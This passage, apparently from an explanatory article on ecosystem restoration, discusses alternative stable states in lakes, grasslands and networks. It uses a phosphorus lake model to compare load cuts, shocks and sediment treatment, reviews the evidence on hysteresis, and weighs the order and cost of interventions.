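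Farmers tend to make poor use of wet years because they often add cattle when the grass is lush. Wild herbivores multiply too, so a wet year can end with fewer seedlings than it began with. Forecasters can predict El Niño only a few months ahead, which leaves little time to arrange fencing or move a herd.

Heavy rain can also help the wrong plants. Holmgren and Scheffer wanted trees to return, but in the grasslands of Arizona and New Mexico woody plants are usually the problem. Holmgren and colleagues note that researchers have linked the spread of shrubs in the Chihuahuan Desert, which includes Jornada, to wetter winters. In the Australian example, very wet years also fill the grassland with shrub seedlings, but the grass that grows in those years can fuel a fire that kills the seedlings. The manager's actions over the next year or two then determine whether the land stays grassland or turns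 to shrubland.

### Lightly and heavily degraded land

The restoration that land needs also depends on how far it has declined. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Does restoration of degraded grasslands follow the theory of multiple stable states?*, combined 8,392 data sets from 247 articles on the Tibetan Plateau, where managers have fenced, fertilised and reseeded degraded grassland. The above-ground weight of grasses rose by 330 per cent, far more than that of other plants. Restoration worked better in wetter areas.

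On lightly and moderately degraded land, the soil quickly returned to a healthy condition. Heavily degraded land also recovered, although researchers had previously classed it as past a point of no return. It took longer, mainly because its soil recovered slowly.

Liu and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of multiple stable states. But a single stable state could produce the same delay, as with the lakes that adjusted slowly. The plateau is also becoming warmer and wetter, which favours plant growth and may account for some of the recovery. The soil result matters to managers whichever explanation is right, because fencing or reseeding may be enough where the soil is still sound, while badly eroded land is likely to need work on the soil itself or much more time.

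## How can the stability landscape itself be changed?

Ranchers who have already removed their livestock from a degraded grassland cannot reduce the driver, grazing, any further. If shrubs or eroded soil now keep the grassland degraded, the ranchers can still change the stability landscape by addressing those causes, for example by bringing back regular fires or repairing the soil.

### The same load, a different landscape

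In the lake model, reshaping the stability landscape means raising b, the loss rate relative to recycling. The table shows the balance points as b rises while the external load stays at a = 0.05.

| Loss rate b | Clear state | Basin boundary | Turbid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.56 | 0.11 | none | none |

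The turbid state and the boundary move towards each other until they meet and disappear. To find where, rearrange the balance equation so that b stands alone:

b = 0.05/x + x/(1 + x²)

For x above about 0.25, the right-hand side peaks at 0.553, when x = 0.89. If b is higher than 0.553, the lake has no balance point in this range, so a turbid lake clears without a shock or any change in the load.

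A cut in the load removes the same amount of phosphorus per unit of time whether the lake is clear or turbid. Raising b removes an amount proportional to x, so it acts about ten times as strongly on the turbid state as on the clear one. Raising b until the turbid state disappears lowers the clear state only from 0.13 to 0.11. Cutting the load enough to do the same would lower the clear state to about 0.04, leaving a cleaner lake.

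The 6 per cent rise in b may not be cheaper than the 60 per cent cut in the load that would also clear the lake. Suppose a quarter of the lake's phosphorus losses leave through the outflow and the rest settle to the bottom. To raise b by 6 per cent, managers would have to increase the outflow by about 25 per cent and find enough clean water to replace the extra outflow. The cut in the load might take only one new sewage works. A lake that starts at b = 0.50 needs an 11 per cent rise, and at a load of 0.08 the turbid state persists until b passes 0.588.

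### Treating the sediment

Managers can weaken phosphorus recycling by binding the phosphorus in the mud with aluminium salts or lanthanum-bearing clay. In Sweden, crews have mixed an aluminium solution with lake water and injected it 10 to 20 centimetres into the mud, at 30 to 75 grams of aluminium per square metre. The dose has to match the amount of phosphate in the mud. *Sediment Remediation with New Composite Sorbent Amendments* gives a calculated dose of 80 grams for a laboratory test on mud from Brunnsviken, where phosphate increases with water depth.

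The same dose can work well in one part of a lake and poorly in another. *The efficiency of phosphate inactivation in the bottom sediments* reports a ten-week laboratory test of calcium and iron salts on mud from two sites in the Brzóza Królewska reservoir in Poland, with the samples kept without oxygen. The lowest dose reduced phosphorus release by 84 per cent in mud from near the dam, but by only 22 per cent in mud from near the inflow. Higher doses reduced it by about 98 per cent near the dam and 76 to 79 per cent near the inflow.

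These tests are too short to show how long a whole lake would stay clear. A trial of Phoslock, a lanthanum clay, described in *Mitigation of CyanoHABs Using Phoslock® to Reduce Water Column Phosphorus*, was also too short. It followed water in enclosures for nine days and clay-capped sediment for up to 28 days. Jar tests also leave out the new phosphorus-rich material that can settle on top of the treated layer in a lake.

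The model can be used to estimate how long a treatment has to last. At a load of 0.05, a treatment that weakens recycling by 20 per cent brings a turbid lake down to x = 0.58, the boundary in the untreated lake, in about 11 units of time. After that, the lake will clear even if the treatment wears off. A treatment that weakens recycling by only 10 per cent has to last about 34 units. At a load of 0.08, where the untreated lake has no clear state, the water turns turbid again once the treatment wears off, however long it lasted.

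Managers can treat or dredge the sediment or lower the water level. They can also plant vegetation to restart the feedback that keeps water clear. Planting makes a lasting change only if the plants spread and persist, so it is just a one-off shock if they soon die. A common rule of thumb is that plants should cover half of the lake, although some lakes have had good water quality with as little as 20 per cent cover.

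### Harvesting plants from a clear lake

Harvesting plants removes the phosphorus they contain, which increases the lake's phosphorus losses, much as raising b does. But the plants also keep the water clear, so harvesting too many can cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* (Kuiper, Verhofstad and colleagues, 2017) uses the PCLake simulation to study this trade-off in a two-metre-deep lake where waterweed grows.

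Without mowing, the clear lake collapsed at a load of 1.61 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day. Mowing once a year for 20 years raised this threshold by up to 7 per cent. Removing an intermediate share of the plants in July or August worked best. In some simulations, mowing removed more than half of the phosphorus that entered the lake that year.

Timing mattered most when the load was high. At 1.4 milligrams, the lake could lose up to 80 per cent of its plants in midsummer and stay clear, but losing 40 per cent in late summer was enough to turn it turbid. Plants cut late have little time to regrow before winter, so they start the next spring at a disadvantage to the algae. In early summer the algae still compete strongly, and cutting the plants helps the algae. In midsummer the plants compete mainly with one another, and those that remain grow faster after a cut. Yearly mowing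 at the wrong time could lower the collapse threshold instead of raising it.

At a load of 1.3 milligrams, removing 90 per cent of the plants each July caused a collapse that became apparent only in the second and third years. Close to the threshold, removing just over 30 per cent for three years in a row was enough to cause a collapse.

This kind of harvesting can make a clear lake somewhat less likely to turn turbid, but it cannot clear a turbid lake, because a turbid lake has few plants to harvest. It is also laborious. Kuiper and colleagues calculate that removing 80 per cent of the plants from a round lake one kilometre across would mean hauling out more than 650 tonnes. The simulated waterweed does not form tubers or other overwintering organs, so lakes whose plants do may respond differently to a late cut.

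### Removing the unwanted states for a while

A sediment treatment that wears off after the lake has crossed the boundary is an example of parameter switching. The operator changes a parameter until the unwanted states disappear, waits for the system to settle in the remaining state, and then restores the parameter. A temporary cut in the driver works the same way.

Kim and Kori (2026), in *Multistability and Control in Ring Networks of Phase Oscillators with Frequency Heterogeneity*, simulated the method in a system with many stable states. The system is a ring of 80 oscillators, units that repeat a cycle as heart cells do. Each oscillator adjusts its timing to its two neighbours. The oscillators can all move in step, or each can run slightly ahead of the next, with the differences adding up to a whole number of cycles around the ring. If the oscillators are identical, every pattern with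 fewer than 20 such cycles in either direction is stable, which makes 39 stable states.

The parameter they switched was the spread in the oscillators' natural speeds. As the spread increases, the patterns disappear one after another, in an order that depends on which oscillators are fast and which are slow. For one set of speeds, when the spread was between about 0.220 and 0.225, only the pattern with a single cycle remained.

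The researchers first let identical oscillators settle from five random starting conditions, which led to several different patterns. They then raised the spread to 0.222, and all five runs moved to the single-cycle pattern. When they set the spread back to zero, the other patterns became stable again, but all five runs stayed in the single-cycle pattern.

The operator does not have to push any oscillator into position, which is useful when a system's state is hard to control directly. But the range of spreads that worked was very narrow, and finding it required a full model and the speed of every oscillator. The operator also cannot freely choose the target pattern, because it has to outlast all the others. This requirement is easy to meet in the lake model, where only one unwanted state has to disappear.

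### Rebuilding a network and then restarting it

Some systems collapse because they have lost parts or connections. Replacing them may not revive the system, for the same reason that returning a lake's nutrient load to its old level may not clear the water. Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020), in *Reviving a failed network through microscopic interventions*, propose first rebuilding the network and then restarting it.

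One of their examples is a network of genes that activate one another. The activity of gene i, written xᵢ, changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢᵃ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼʰ/(1 + xⱼʰ)

The first term is decay, with an exponent a that is unrelated to the lake's load. The sum is the activation the gene receives from its neighbours, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of each link and h sets how sharply activation rises with a neighbour's activity. If every gene is inactive, none can activate another, so the failed state remains stable even after all the links are restored.

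The first step is to add or strengthen links until activity can spread. The network doesn't have to return to its original form. In a simulated yeast network that had lost 30 per cent of its parts, some permanently, three different repairs worked. One relied mainly on strengthening the remaining links, another on adding parts and links.

In the second step, an operator holds a single node at a fixed level of activity. Its neighbours respond, then their neighbours, and so on. If activity remains high far from the held node, the whole network has entered the basin of the active state, and the operator can release the node. If activity fades with distance, the network fails again when the operator releases the node.

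Sanhedrai and colleagues derived an equation that predicts the activity of each ring of neighbours from that of the ring before it, so they could calculate in advance whether a restart would work. In a sparse network, where each neighbour led to about three others, no push on one node could restart the system. When each neighbour led to about ten others and the links had the same average strength, a push of 0.9 failed and a push of 1.1 succeeded, as the theory predicted. The predictions also held in simulations on tens of thousands of random networks and on the measured protein networks of yeast and human cells.

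In a model of gut bacteria, a shock revived the community only after researchers reshaped the network of interactions between species. About three quarters of these interactions were harmful, mostly because species competed for the same nutrients. Boosting one species, *Pseudomonas putida*, did not revive the community at first, although it ranked sixth for the number of other species it could reach. The researchers then simulated supplements of glucose, pantothenic acid and nitrate, which removed some of the competition, and the same boost succeeded. Nobody has tested this on real gut bacteria, and the theory assumes that nodes help one another.

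The operator can also hold some nodes active permanently. Sanhedrai and Havlin (2023), in *Sustaining a network by controlling a fraction of nodes*, showed that this can remove the failed state altogether. For the gene network with a = 1 and h = 2, the average activity x of the other nodes is in balance when

x = β[(1 − ρ)x²/(1 + x²) + ρΔ²/(1 + Δ²)]

Here β combines the number and strength of the links, ρ is the share of nodes held active, and Δ is the activity at which the operator holds them. Dividing by β(1 − ρ) gives the balance equation of the lake model. The held nodes correspond to the external load, and 1/(β(1 − ρ)) corresponds to b.

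In the network, however, the low state is the bad one. Holding enough nodes active removes it, just as a high enough load removes a lake's clear state. With β = 3.1 and Δ = 5, holding 3 per cent of the nodes active is enough. If the operator can hold nodes at very high activity, one node in nine is enough to prevent abrupt collapse at any β. This fraction corresponds to b = 0.65 in the lake model, above which the lake cannot get stuck.

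### Should restoration target the feedbacks?

Suding, Gross and Houseman argued in 2004 that restoration has to take account of the feedbacks that hold a degraded ecosystem in place. *Explore before you restore* (Maes, Perring and colleagues, including Suding, 2024) makes a version of the same argument. It points out that restoration guidelines usually treat resilience, the ability to absorb a disturbance without changing state, as something to increase. But a degraded ecosystem can be resilient too, and in that case restoration has to reduce its resilience. The paper's review of international guidelines found 298 uses of "resilience" and none of "regime shift", the usual term for a change from one stable state to another.

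They recommend stopping the driver and weakening the feedbacks together, as in these examples.

| Degraded system | What keeps it degraded | Stopping the driver | Further measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon floodplain forest turned to savanna | Few trees produce few seeds | Prevent fires | Sow trees, improve the soil |
| Coral reef covered in algae | Algae crowd out young corals, and few fish eat the algae | Reduce fishing and nutrient pollution | Introduce algae-eating fish |
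| Acidified forest soil | Toxic aluminium stays in the soil, and earthworms return slowly | Stop planting acidifying trees | Add lime and soil animals, plant trees with nutrient-rich litter |
| Rainforest overgrown with woody climbers | Climbers slow the growth of trees | Stop felling | Cut the climbers |

The floodplain forest can need the further measures if it burns more than once. After a single fire, the store of seeds in the soil can recover, and preventing more fires may be enough. After a second fire, the land stays open, and the forest is unlikely to return unless people also sow trees. Two of the measures in the last column, cutting climbers and releasing fish, are shocks rather than changes to the stability landscape.

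Feedbacks are hard to identify in practice. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that identifying them is slow and expensive, and that restoration teams lack practical tools for detecting hysteresis. Field experiments could measure hysteresis, but most teams don't have the time or money to run them. No one has properly tested whether assessing feedbacks first improves restoration, and ecologists still disagree about how useful the idea of regime shifts is.

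A good model makes it easier to choose which parameters to change. Moreno-Morton and Franci (2022), in *Control of multistability through local sensitivity analysis*, proved that in certain systems with one variable, a change that speeds up the return to a stable state after a small disturbance also enlarges that state's basin. This suggests calculating how strongly each parameter affects the speed of return to the good state, adjusting the most influential ones slightly, and repeating. The method requires the system's equations, and for systems with more variables, they support it with a plausible argument, not a proof.

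Another objection is that eliminating unwanted states can rearrange the whole landscape and produce new, complicated basins. Zhang, Páez Chávez and colleagues (2021) give this warning in *Controlling coexisting attractors of a class of non-autonomous dynamical systems*, and therefore prefer to guide the system from one state to another. Their method compares the system with the desired state at each moment and adjusts a parameter to bring the two closer. Once they nearly match, the parameter returns to its original value, which restores the original landscape.

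Their examples are vibrating mechanical systems, which can have many more stable states than the lake model, so they are weak evidence about how often the problem would arise in an ecosystem. But they are a reason to test a lasting change on a small scale first. The lake equation can't show this risk, because it never has more than two stable states.

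## How can one tell whether a system is really stuck?

A lake that stays turbid after its nutrient load has fallen may be trapped in one of two stable states, or turbidity may be its only stable state because the load is still too high. The two cases can look identical but need different treatment.

Two model lakes, both at x = 1.31, illustrate why. The first has b = 0.52 and a load of 0.05, as before, and is trapped. The second has b = 0.70 and a load of 0.285. Because its b is above 0.65, it has only one stable state at any load. The table shows where each lake settles after a cut in its load.

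| Load, as a share of the present load | Lake with two stable states | Lake with one stable state |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 70 per cent | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 50 per cent | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| 30 per cent | 0.03 | 0.16 |

If managers leave the load unchanged and use a shock to lower x to 0.30, the trapped lake keeps clearing by itself and settles at 0.13. The other lake returns to 1.20 after about 9 units of model time. When there is only one stable state, a shock helps temporarily at best, but every cut in the load brings some improvement.

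Managers often intervene without knowing whether a change is reversible, according to *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems* by Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues. The paper includes reversibility among 18 priority research questions.

### A test on 902 lakes

Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* that alternative stable states do not explain how algae in shallow lakes respond to nutrients, even though these lakes are the standard example of such states. They used 2,986 summer averages of chlorophyll, phosphorus and nitrogen from 902 lakes with a mean depth of less than three metres, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States.

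If lakes have two stable states, lakes with similar nutrient concentrations should form two groups, one with few algae and one with many. In any single summer, weather and fish also affect the amount of algae, which makes this pattern harder to see. Averaging several years removes much of this noise, so the two groups should become clearer. If there is only one relation between nutrients and algae, averaging should instead move the lakes closer to a single line.

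The researchers applied three tests as they averaged more years:

- whether a straight-line model explained more of the variation in chlorophyll
- whether the lakes' distances from that line formed one cluster or two
- whether the chlorophyll values themselves had one peak or two.

The tests were first tried on simulated lakes. In one version, all lakes followed the same line. In the other, a third of the data came from lakes in one state, a third from lakes in a second state, and a third from lakes that could switch between them. The tests distinguished the two versions when several years of data were averaged, but were inconclusive with data from single years.

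The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes that had a single line. The table shows the percentage of the variation in chlorophyll that phosphorus explained. Both percentages in each row come from the same lakes.

| Years averaged | Lakes with enough data | Explained using single years | Explained using averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 902 | 44% | – |
| 2 | 203 | 64% | 72% |
| 3 | 142 | 68% | 78% |
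| 4 | 124 | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 99 | 70% | 83% |

Neither of the other two tests showed two groups. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the theory of alternative stable states "does not stand the test of time". The rise from 44 to 83 per cent exaggerates the effect of averaging, because only 99 lakes had records long enough for the last row. For those lakes, averaging raised the figure from 70 to 83 per cent.

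Some of the same researchers found a similar relation in a larger set of long records. Graeber, McCarthy and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes*, used five-year moving averages from 159 lakes up to six metres deep. Phosphorus and nitrogen together typically explained 87 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll, but only about 12 per cent of its short-term departures from those averages. The two studies share some Danish data, so the second is not a fully independent check.

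### What the result rules out

The 2023 study is good evidence that shallow lakes in these regions do not commonly have two lasting levels of algae at the same nutrient concentration, but it is weaker evidence against a trap that works through the nutrients themselves.

The researchers compared algae with the phosphorus in the water, not with the external load. In the lake model, the clear and turbid states differ in x, the phosphorus in the water. If algae increase in proportion to phosphorus, both states lie on the same straight line. At Lake Væng, removing fish also lowered the phosphorus in the water, so a graph of algae against phosphorus would hide part of the effect of the removal. Two such states should still leave a gap between low and high chlorophyll values, and the researchers found none, but pooling lakes with many different loads and depths could fill that gap.

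Some of the relation is also built into the measurements, because total phosphorus includes the phosphorus inside algae, which can hold most of a lake's phosphorus in summer. Graeber and colleagues acknowledge this and say that further work must establish whether the relation is causal.

Two states should be easiest to find at intermediate nutrient concentrations, where both could exist. Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis for this range and again found no sign of two groups, but the result was less certain because only 27 lakes in the range had five-year averages. At 1.6 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, the average in the real data, a clear lake in their main simulation had 64 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre and a turbid one had 242. A smaller difference, or one found in only a few lakes, would be harder to detect.

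In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), Graeber advises managers that measures such as adding predatory fish cannot stabilise a shallow lake in the long term, and that the only solution is to keep reducing nutrient inputs. Lakes often relapse after fish removal, which supports this advice as a general rule. But Lake Wingra was still clear 17 years after a single carp removal, so the rule probably has exceptions. The study also includes little about alternative states that differ mainly in their fish, as at Takvatn.

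Other researchers had already questioned how common such states are. Davidson and colleagues cite a review in which very few of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh waters met strict criteria. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* examined nine long lake records and found that many accepted regime shifts were not critical transitions (jumps between alternative stable states).

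The dispute continues, and *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) presents both the two-state theory and the evidence for a single line. It also notes that some researchers prefer "regime" to "state" because lakes keep fluctuating.

### Evidence for two states

The most convincing test is an experiment that holds all outside conditions constant and starts the same system from different population sizes. If the populations settle in different lasting states, the system has more than one stable state. Paige and colleagues explain that to show hysteresis, the researcher also has to change the driver and show that the system returns along a different path from the one it took out. Such experiments are rarely possible on a whole lake or forest.

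A 2005 review by Schröder, Persson and De Roos covers direct experiments on alternative stable states. Early claims that such states exist could be unreliable. In 1974, for example, Sutherland studied the animals and plants that settle on underwater surfaces and called multiple stable points "an undeniable reality", but he could not repeat his results.

Results from some small, controlled systems show that hysteresis is possible, but not how common it is in lakes. *Foundation species stabilize an alternative eutrophic state in nutrient-disturbed ponds* reports that, in artificial ponds given extra nutrients, certain influential species stabilised a different nutrient-rich state by changing the community of microbes. *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis* describes an even smaller ecosystem, the insect-digesting leaf of a pitcher plant. Depending on how much protein the leaves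 received, the oxygen in them either tracked the additions or fell and recovered along different paths.

Takvatn is probably the best whole-lake evidence of a system that was really stuck, because its fish community stayed changed for three decades after the cull. Lake Veluwe is weaker evidence, because slow responses make the gap between its two thresholds look wider than it is.

### Transients that look stable

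A system may also be in a long transient, a temporary condition that changes so slowly that it looks stable.

The model lake goes through such a transient when its load is just below the recovery threshold. At b = 0.52 and a load of 0.019, the turbid state no longer exists, but x takes about 180 time units to fall from 1.06 to 0.86.

In real lakes, long-lived fish, buried seeds and the structure and chemistry of the sediment all reflect past conditions and change slowly enough to cause this. Davidson and colleagues cite delays of 10 to 15 years before fish and plants responded to a change in nutrients. They therefore accept that a lake can be out of balance with its nutrients for a long time, but they do not count this as a second stable state.

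Some lakes alternate regularly between clear and turbid water. Krueger and colleagues describe one explanation, in which plants keep the water clear for some years but also cause nutrients to build up. The sediment eventually releases phosphorus, and the plants lose their dominance. In such a lake, neither state is stable, even if each lasts for years.

A transient may end without any intervention, but managers may not want to wait decades. In the example above, a shock that lowered x from 1.06 to 0.86 would shorten the transient by about 180 units of time. Because there is no longer a basin boundary to cross, even a shock too small to move a lake out of a stable bad state can speed up the recovery of a lake in a transient.

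### Trying a small shock

A small trial shock can help distinguish a stable state from a transient. After a slight reduction in phosphorus, x soon returns to 1.31 in both model lakes that were at that level, but it does not climb back in the transient lake. However, a small shock cannot show whether a stable system has a second stable state, because the system returns to its starting point whether or not it has one.

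To find a second stable state, managers need a shock large enough to reach it, and then they have to wait to see whether the system stays there. *Drying out fish ponds, for an entire growth season* followed ponds after farmers left them dry for one growing season. Plants dominated in the first year after refilling, covering about half of each pond on average. Algae gradually replaced them over the next two years and dominated by the fourth. A trial that ended after one year would have looked like a success. Farmers manage these ponds for fish production, so the timing may not apply to natural lakes.

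The speed at which a system returns to its stable state after a small disturbance also provides some evidence. In the trapped model lake, a disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 6 units of time at a load of 0.05, but takes 13 units at a load of 0.025, which is closer to the recovery threshold. Slower returns may therefore mean that a cut in the load is starting to weaken the bad state. But slowing alone does not prove that there are two stable states, because the lake with only one also slows down, from 3 units at its present load to 17 at a load of 0.15, where x responds steeply to the load.

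Researchers have tried to use this slowing, along with larger fluctuations, as an early warning of sudden change. In one whole-lake experiment, these signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished shifting, but most of the warning methods performed poorly on the nine lake records mentioned above.

### Raising and lowering the driver

A more direct test for hysteresis is to raise the driver, then lower it, and check whether the system changes at the same driver level each time. The driver has to change slowly, because a delayed response can look like hysteresis.

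The model lake with b = 0.70 has only one stable state. If its load rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.30 over 50 units of time and then falls at the same rate, x is 0.68 when the load passes 0.20 on the way up and 1.07 on the way down. If the load were held at 0.20, x would eventually settle at 1.00 in either case. To avoid mistaking this lag for a second stable state, the researcher has to hold the load at each level until the lake stops changing, which could take a decade or more in a real lake.

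Deliberately polluting a lake is rarely acceptable, so researchers usually study changes that happen anyway. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* examined Lake Sanabria in Spain, where the water is replaced more slowly when less rain falls. The paper used five criteria for a jump between alternative states: an abrupt shift, a self-reinforcing feedback, a gradual change in the driver, two clusters of values, and hysteresis. The lake met some of these, but a second cluster was only beginning to appear. Testing for hysteresis would require a longer record that included several wet and dry periods.

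### Comparing sites

Managers who cannot wait decades can compare many sites at once. If similar sites fall into two distinct groups, each group may represent a stable state. Paige and colleagues stress that this works only if the sample includes sites in both basins of attraction and each site has had time to settle. The sites also need similar environments, which is hard to ensure.

In the tropics, for example, places with intermediate rainfall tend to have either dense forest or open savanna. Fire could make both states stable, because it keeps trees out of savanna, while dense forest shades out the grass that fuels fires. But differences in the local environment could also explain why some places are forest and others are savanna.

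Two groups can appear even if every site has only one stable state. Suppose many lakes have b = 0.70 and their loads are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.30. Only about a fifth settle between x = 0.4 and x = 0.9, with denser clusters on either side, because x rises steeply with the load in that range. Measuring the load at each site would reveal this, since every high x would come with a high load.

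### Using long records

Long records can show whether a condition outlasts the slowest parts of the system. At the San Simon exclosures, the shrubland seemed permanent after 20 years without livestock but no longer did after 39. Sediment can extend a lake's record much further back. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes sediment evidence that a lake flickered between clear and turbid conditions for years before it became lastingly turbid. This fits a system with two states, but random disturbances can also make a system with only one state appear to have two.

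Many short records may partly replace one long one. *Reconstructing ecological community dynamics from limited observations* (2025) tested this with data from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Its method could locate the stable states from 50 measurements, arranged as ten series of five, whereas an earlier analysis had used 60,000. This could make monitoring cheaper, but short series may still miss changes that take decades.

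Because stable states and long transients are hard to tell apart, Paige and colleagues advise managers to consider how each action would work out in both cases. In the lake model, a lasting cut in the load helps either way.

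## Do the strategies work better together, and what do they cost?

Cutting the load reduces the shock needed to clear a lake, even when the cut is too small to clear it alone. The table shows the size of this reduction in the lake model with b = 0.52, starting from a lake settled in its turbid state. The last column gives the rise in phosphorus that would tip the lake back into the turbid state after it has cleared.

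| External load a | Phosphorus to remove | Share of the lake's phosphorus | Rise that would tip the cleared lake back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.02 | 72% | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 56% | 0.45 |
| 0.03 | 0.41 | 36% | 0.68 |
| 0.025 | 0.30 | 27% | 0.76 |
| below 0.020 | none | none | no rise is large enough |

The row for 0.03 is easy to check. The basin boundary is at x = 0.75, where the lake loses 0.52 × 0.75 = 0.39 and gains the same amount, 0.36 from recycling and 0.03 from inflow. Losses and gains also balance at x = 1.165, the turbid state. Moving the lake from 1.165 to 0.75 means removing 36 per cent of its phosphorus.

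Part of the benefit is immediate. When the load drops from 0.05 to 0.03, the boundary moves from 0.58 to 0.75, which reduces the necessary shock from 0.73 to 0.56 before x has changed. About 20 time units later, x has fallen to 1.18 and a shock of 0.43 is enough.

A lower load also slows the return of phosphorus while crews are removing it. The removal rate they have to exceed falls from 0.030 per unit of time at a load of 0.05 to 0.010 at a load of 0.03. A crew that can remove 0.020 per unit of time could therefore clear the lake only at the lower load.

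The percentages depend on b, but cutting the load helps even where it could never clear the lake alone. With b = 0.49, the shock must remove 70 per cent of the phosphorus at a load of 0.05, but only 33 per cent if the inflow stops completely.

### Which measure should come first?

Given these numbers, it seems best to cut the driver first, then apply the shock, and then protect the new state until its own feedbacks can hold it. If crews start with the shock, they have little time to cut the load afterward. For example, lowering x to 0.70 would be enough at a load of 0.03, but if the load is still 0.05, x starts rising again and passes 0.75 after about three units of time. Cutting the load to 0.03 after that is too late for the shock to work.

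The mud keeps releasing phosphorus after the external load is cut, so crews who remove fish soon afterwards may still face a load shown in one of the table's upper rows. They can wait, treat the sediment, or accept that they may have to remove fish again.

Protection matters most in the first years, before plants and predatory fish are established. Managers can then keep the load low, remove returning fish, and limit the catch of predators, as at Takvatn. Some of these restrictions can end later, but if the load returns from 0.03 to 0.05, a rise of 0.45 would be enough to tip the lake back, instead of 0.68.

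The shock should come first when waiting would mean a much larger one is needed. Suppose a storm has pushed a clear lake to x = 0.65 at a load of 0.05. Removing slightly more than 0.07 now would return the lake to its clear state. If nothing is done, x reaches 1.20 in about 25 units of time, and once the lake has settled, the necessary shock is 0.73. Shrubs in grassland pose the same problem, because fire kills seedlings more easily than grown shrubs.

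Another reason to start with the shock is that a species needed for recovery may disappear while managers are still reducing the driver. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) simulates farm phosphorus passing through upland soils, so changes on the farms take time to reach the water. If the last plant beds would otherwise die during this delay, regular fish removal could keep them alive, even while the phosphorus load is still too high for a lasting recovery.

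Phosphorus can build up in the mud again after dredging if the inflow has not been cut, so a growing store of it is not a reason to dredge first.

### Lakes that received both kinds of treatment

Of the lakes described so far, Lake Veluwe is the best-documented case of combined strategies. Going by the dates Ibelings and colleagues give, it lost its clear state for almost 30 years, and more than half of that time came after the nutrient load was cut in 1979.

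Two other lakes show what can happen when one part is missing or too weak. According to Meyers's summary, Shagawa Lake was still in poor condition years after a deep cut in its nutrient load. Lake Væng cleared after fish were removed but relapsed while its load was still too high. The lakes differ in depth, water supply and much else, so the comparison supports the sequence but doesn't prove it.

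Wagener cites work by Hein, who compared ways to clear the water in the four largest lakes of De Wieden, a wetland in the north-east of the Netherlands. The cheapest effective plan combined cutting phosphorus inflow by three tonnes a year with removing bottom-feeding fish. It would cost an estimated 5 million euros a year.

Costs vary widely among the more than 25 lake restoration methods described in a National Academies Press chapter. According to the chapter, chemical treatment is affordable only in small and medium-sized lakes, while biological methods can be cheap even in large ones because they cost little to start and need no labour or maintenance afterwards. However, fish removal often has to be repeated, so it does need further labour.

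Combining measures does not necessarily save money. In the model, permanently lowering the load from 0.05 to 0.03 keeps out 0.02 units of phosphorus per unit of time. At a discount rate of 3 per cent per unit of time, that is equivalent to keeping out 0.67 units today (0.02/0.03). The lower load reduces the required shock by 0.32 units. The savings from the smaller shock therefore cover the cost of the load cut only if keeping out a unit of phosphorus costs less than about half as much as removing one. If it costs more, the load cut is worthwhile only if its other benefits, mainly a lower risk of relapse, make up the difference.

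### How close to the threshold is it safe to go?

Economists usually treat the choice of load as a trade-off between farming, which pollutes the lake, and everything that people lose when the water is turbid. A common way to score the outcome is

W = ln a − cx²

The first term is the benefit of farming, which rises with the load but by less and less. The second is the damage from phosphorus, and c is the weight society gives to that damage.

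For b = 0.52 and c = 1.3, Wagener finds that the best constant load is about 0.072. The lake collapses at a load of 0.074. A planner who relies fully on the model therefore sets the load within 3 per cent of the collapse threshold, where a small error in the model or a random disturbance could cause a collapse.

The clear lake scores −2.72 at a load of 0.072 and −2.85 at 0.060. If the lake tips at 0.072 and the load stays there, the score drops to −5.29. Choosing the lower load therefore lowers the score by 0.13, while tipping lowers it by 2.57, so the lower load is the better choice if 0.072 carries more than about a 5 per cent risk of a lasting collapse and 0.060 carries none.

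Delay supports the same conclusion. Suppose the load on a clear lake has crept up to 0.08, and managers need time to bring it back to 0.05. Starting from x = 0.20, the lake passes 0.58 after about 35 units of time. It recovers by itself only if the load is back at 0.05 before then. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about a lake's response and delays in carrying out policy are both reasons to set a lower target load than one calculated without them.

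### When is it better to live with the bad state?

Restoring a lake that has already tipped means paying first and benefiting later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the clean-up takes and on the discount rate, ρ, which measures how much less people value later benefits.

Take a simple choice between two courses. Managers can leave the lake turbid, or they can hold the load at 0.01 until x reaches 0.13. During the clean-up, society is worse off by K per unit of time than if it had left the lake alone, and afterwards it is better off by G for ever. If the clean-up lasts T units, the cost today is K(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ and the gain today is Ge^(−ρT)/ρ. Restoration pays if

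T < ln(1 + G/K)/ρ

In the model with b = 0.52, the clean-up takes about 17 units starting from x = 0.80, 35 from x = 1.00, and 53 from the turbid state at x = 1.31. If the yearly gain equals the yearly cost, the formula gives these limits.

| Discount rate per unit of time | Longest clean-up worth paying for | Restoration pays from |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 units | any x up to 1.31 |
| 2% | 35 units | x below 0.99 |
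| 3% | 23 units | x below 0.88 |
| 5% | 14 units | x below 0.74 |

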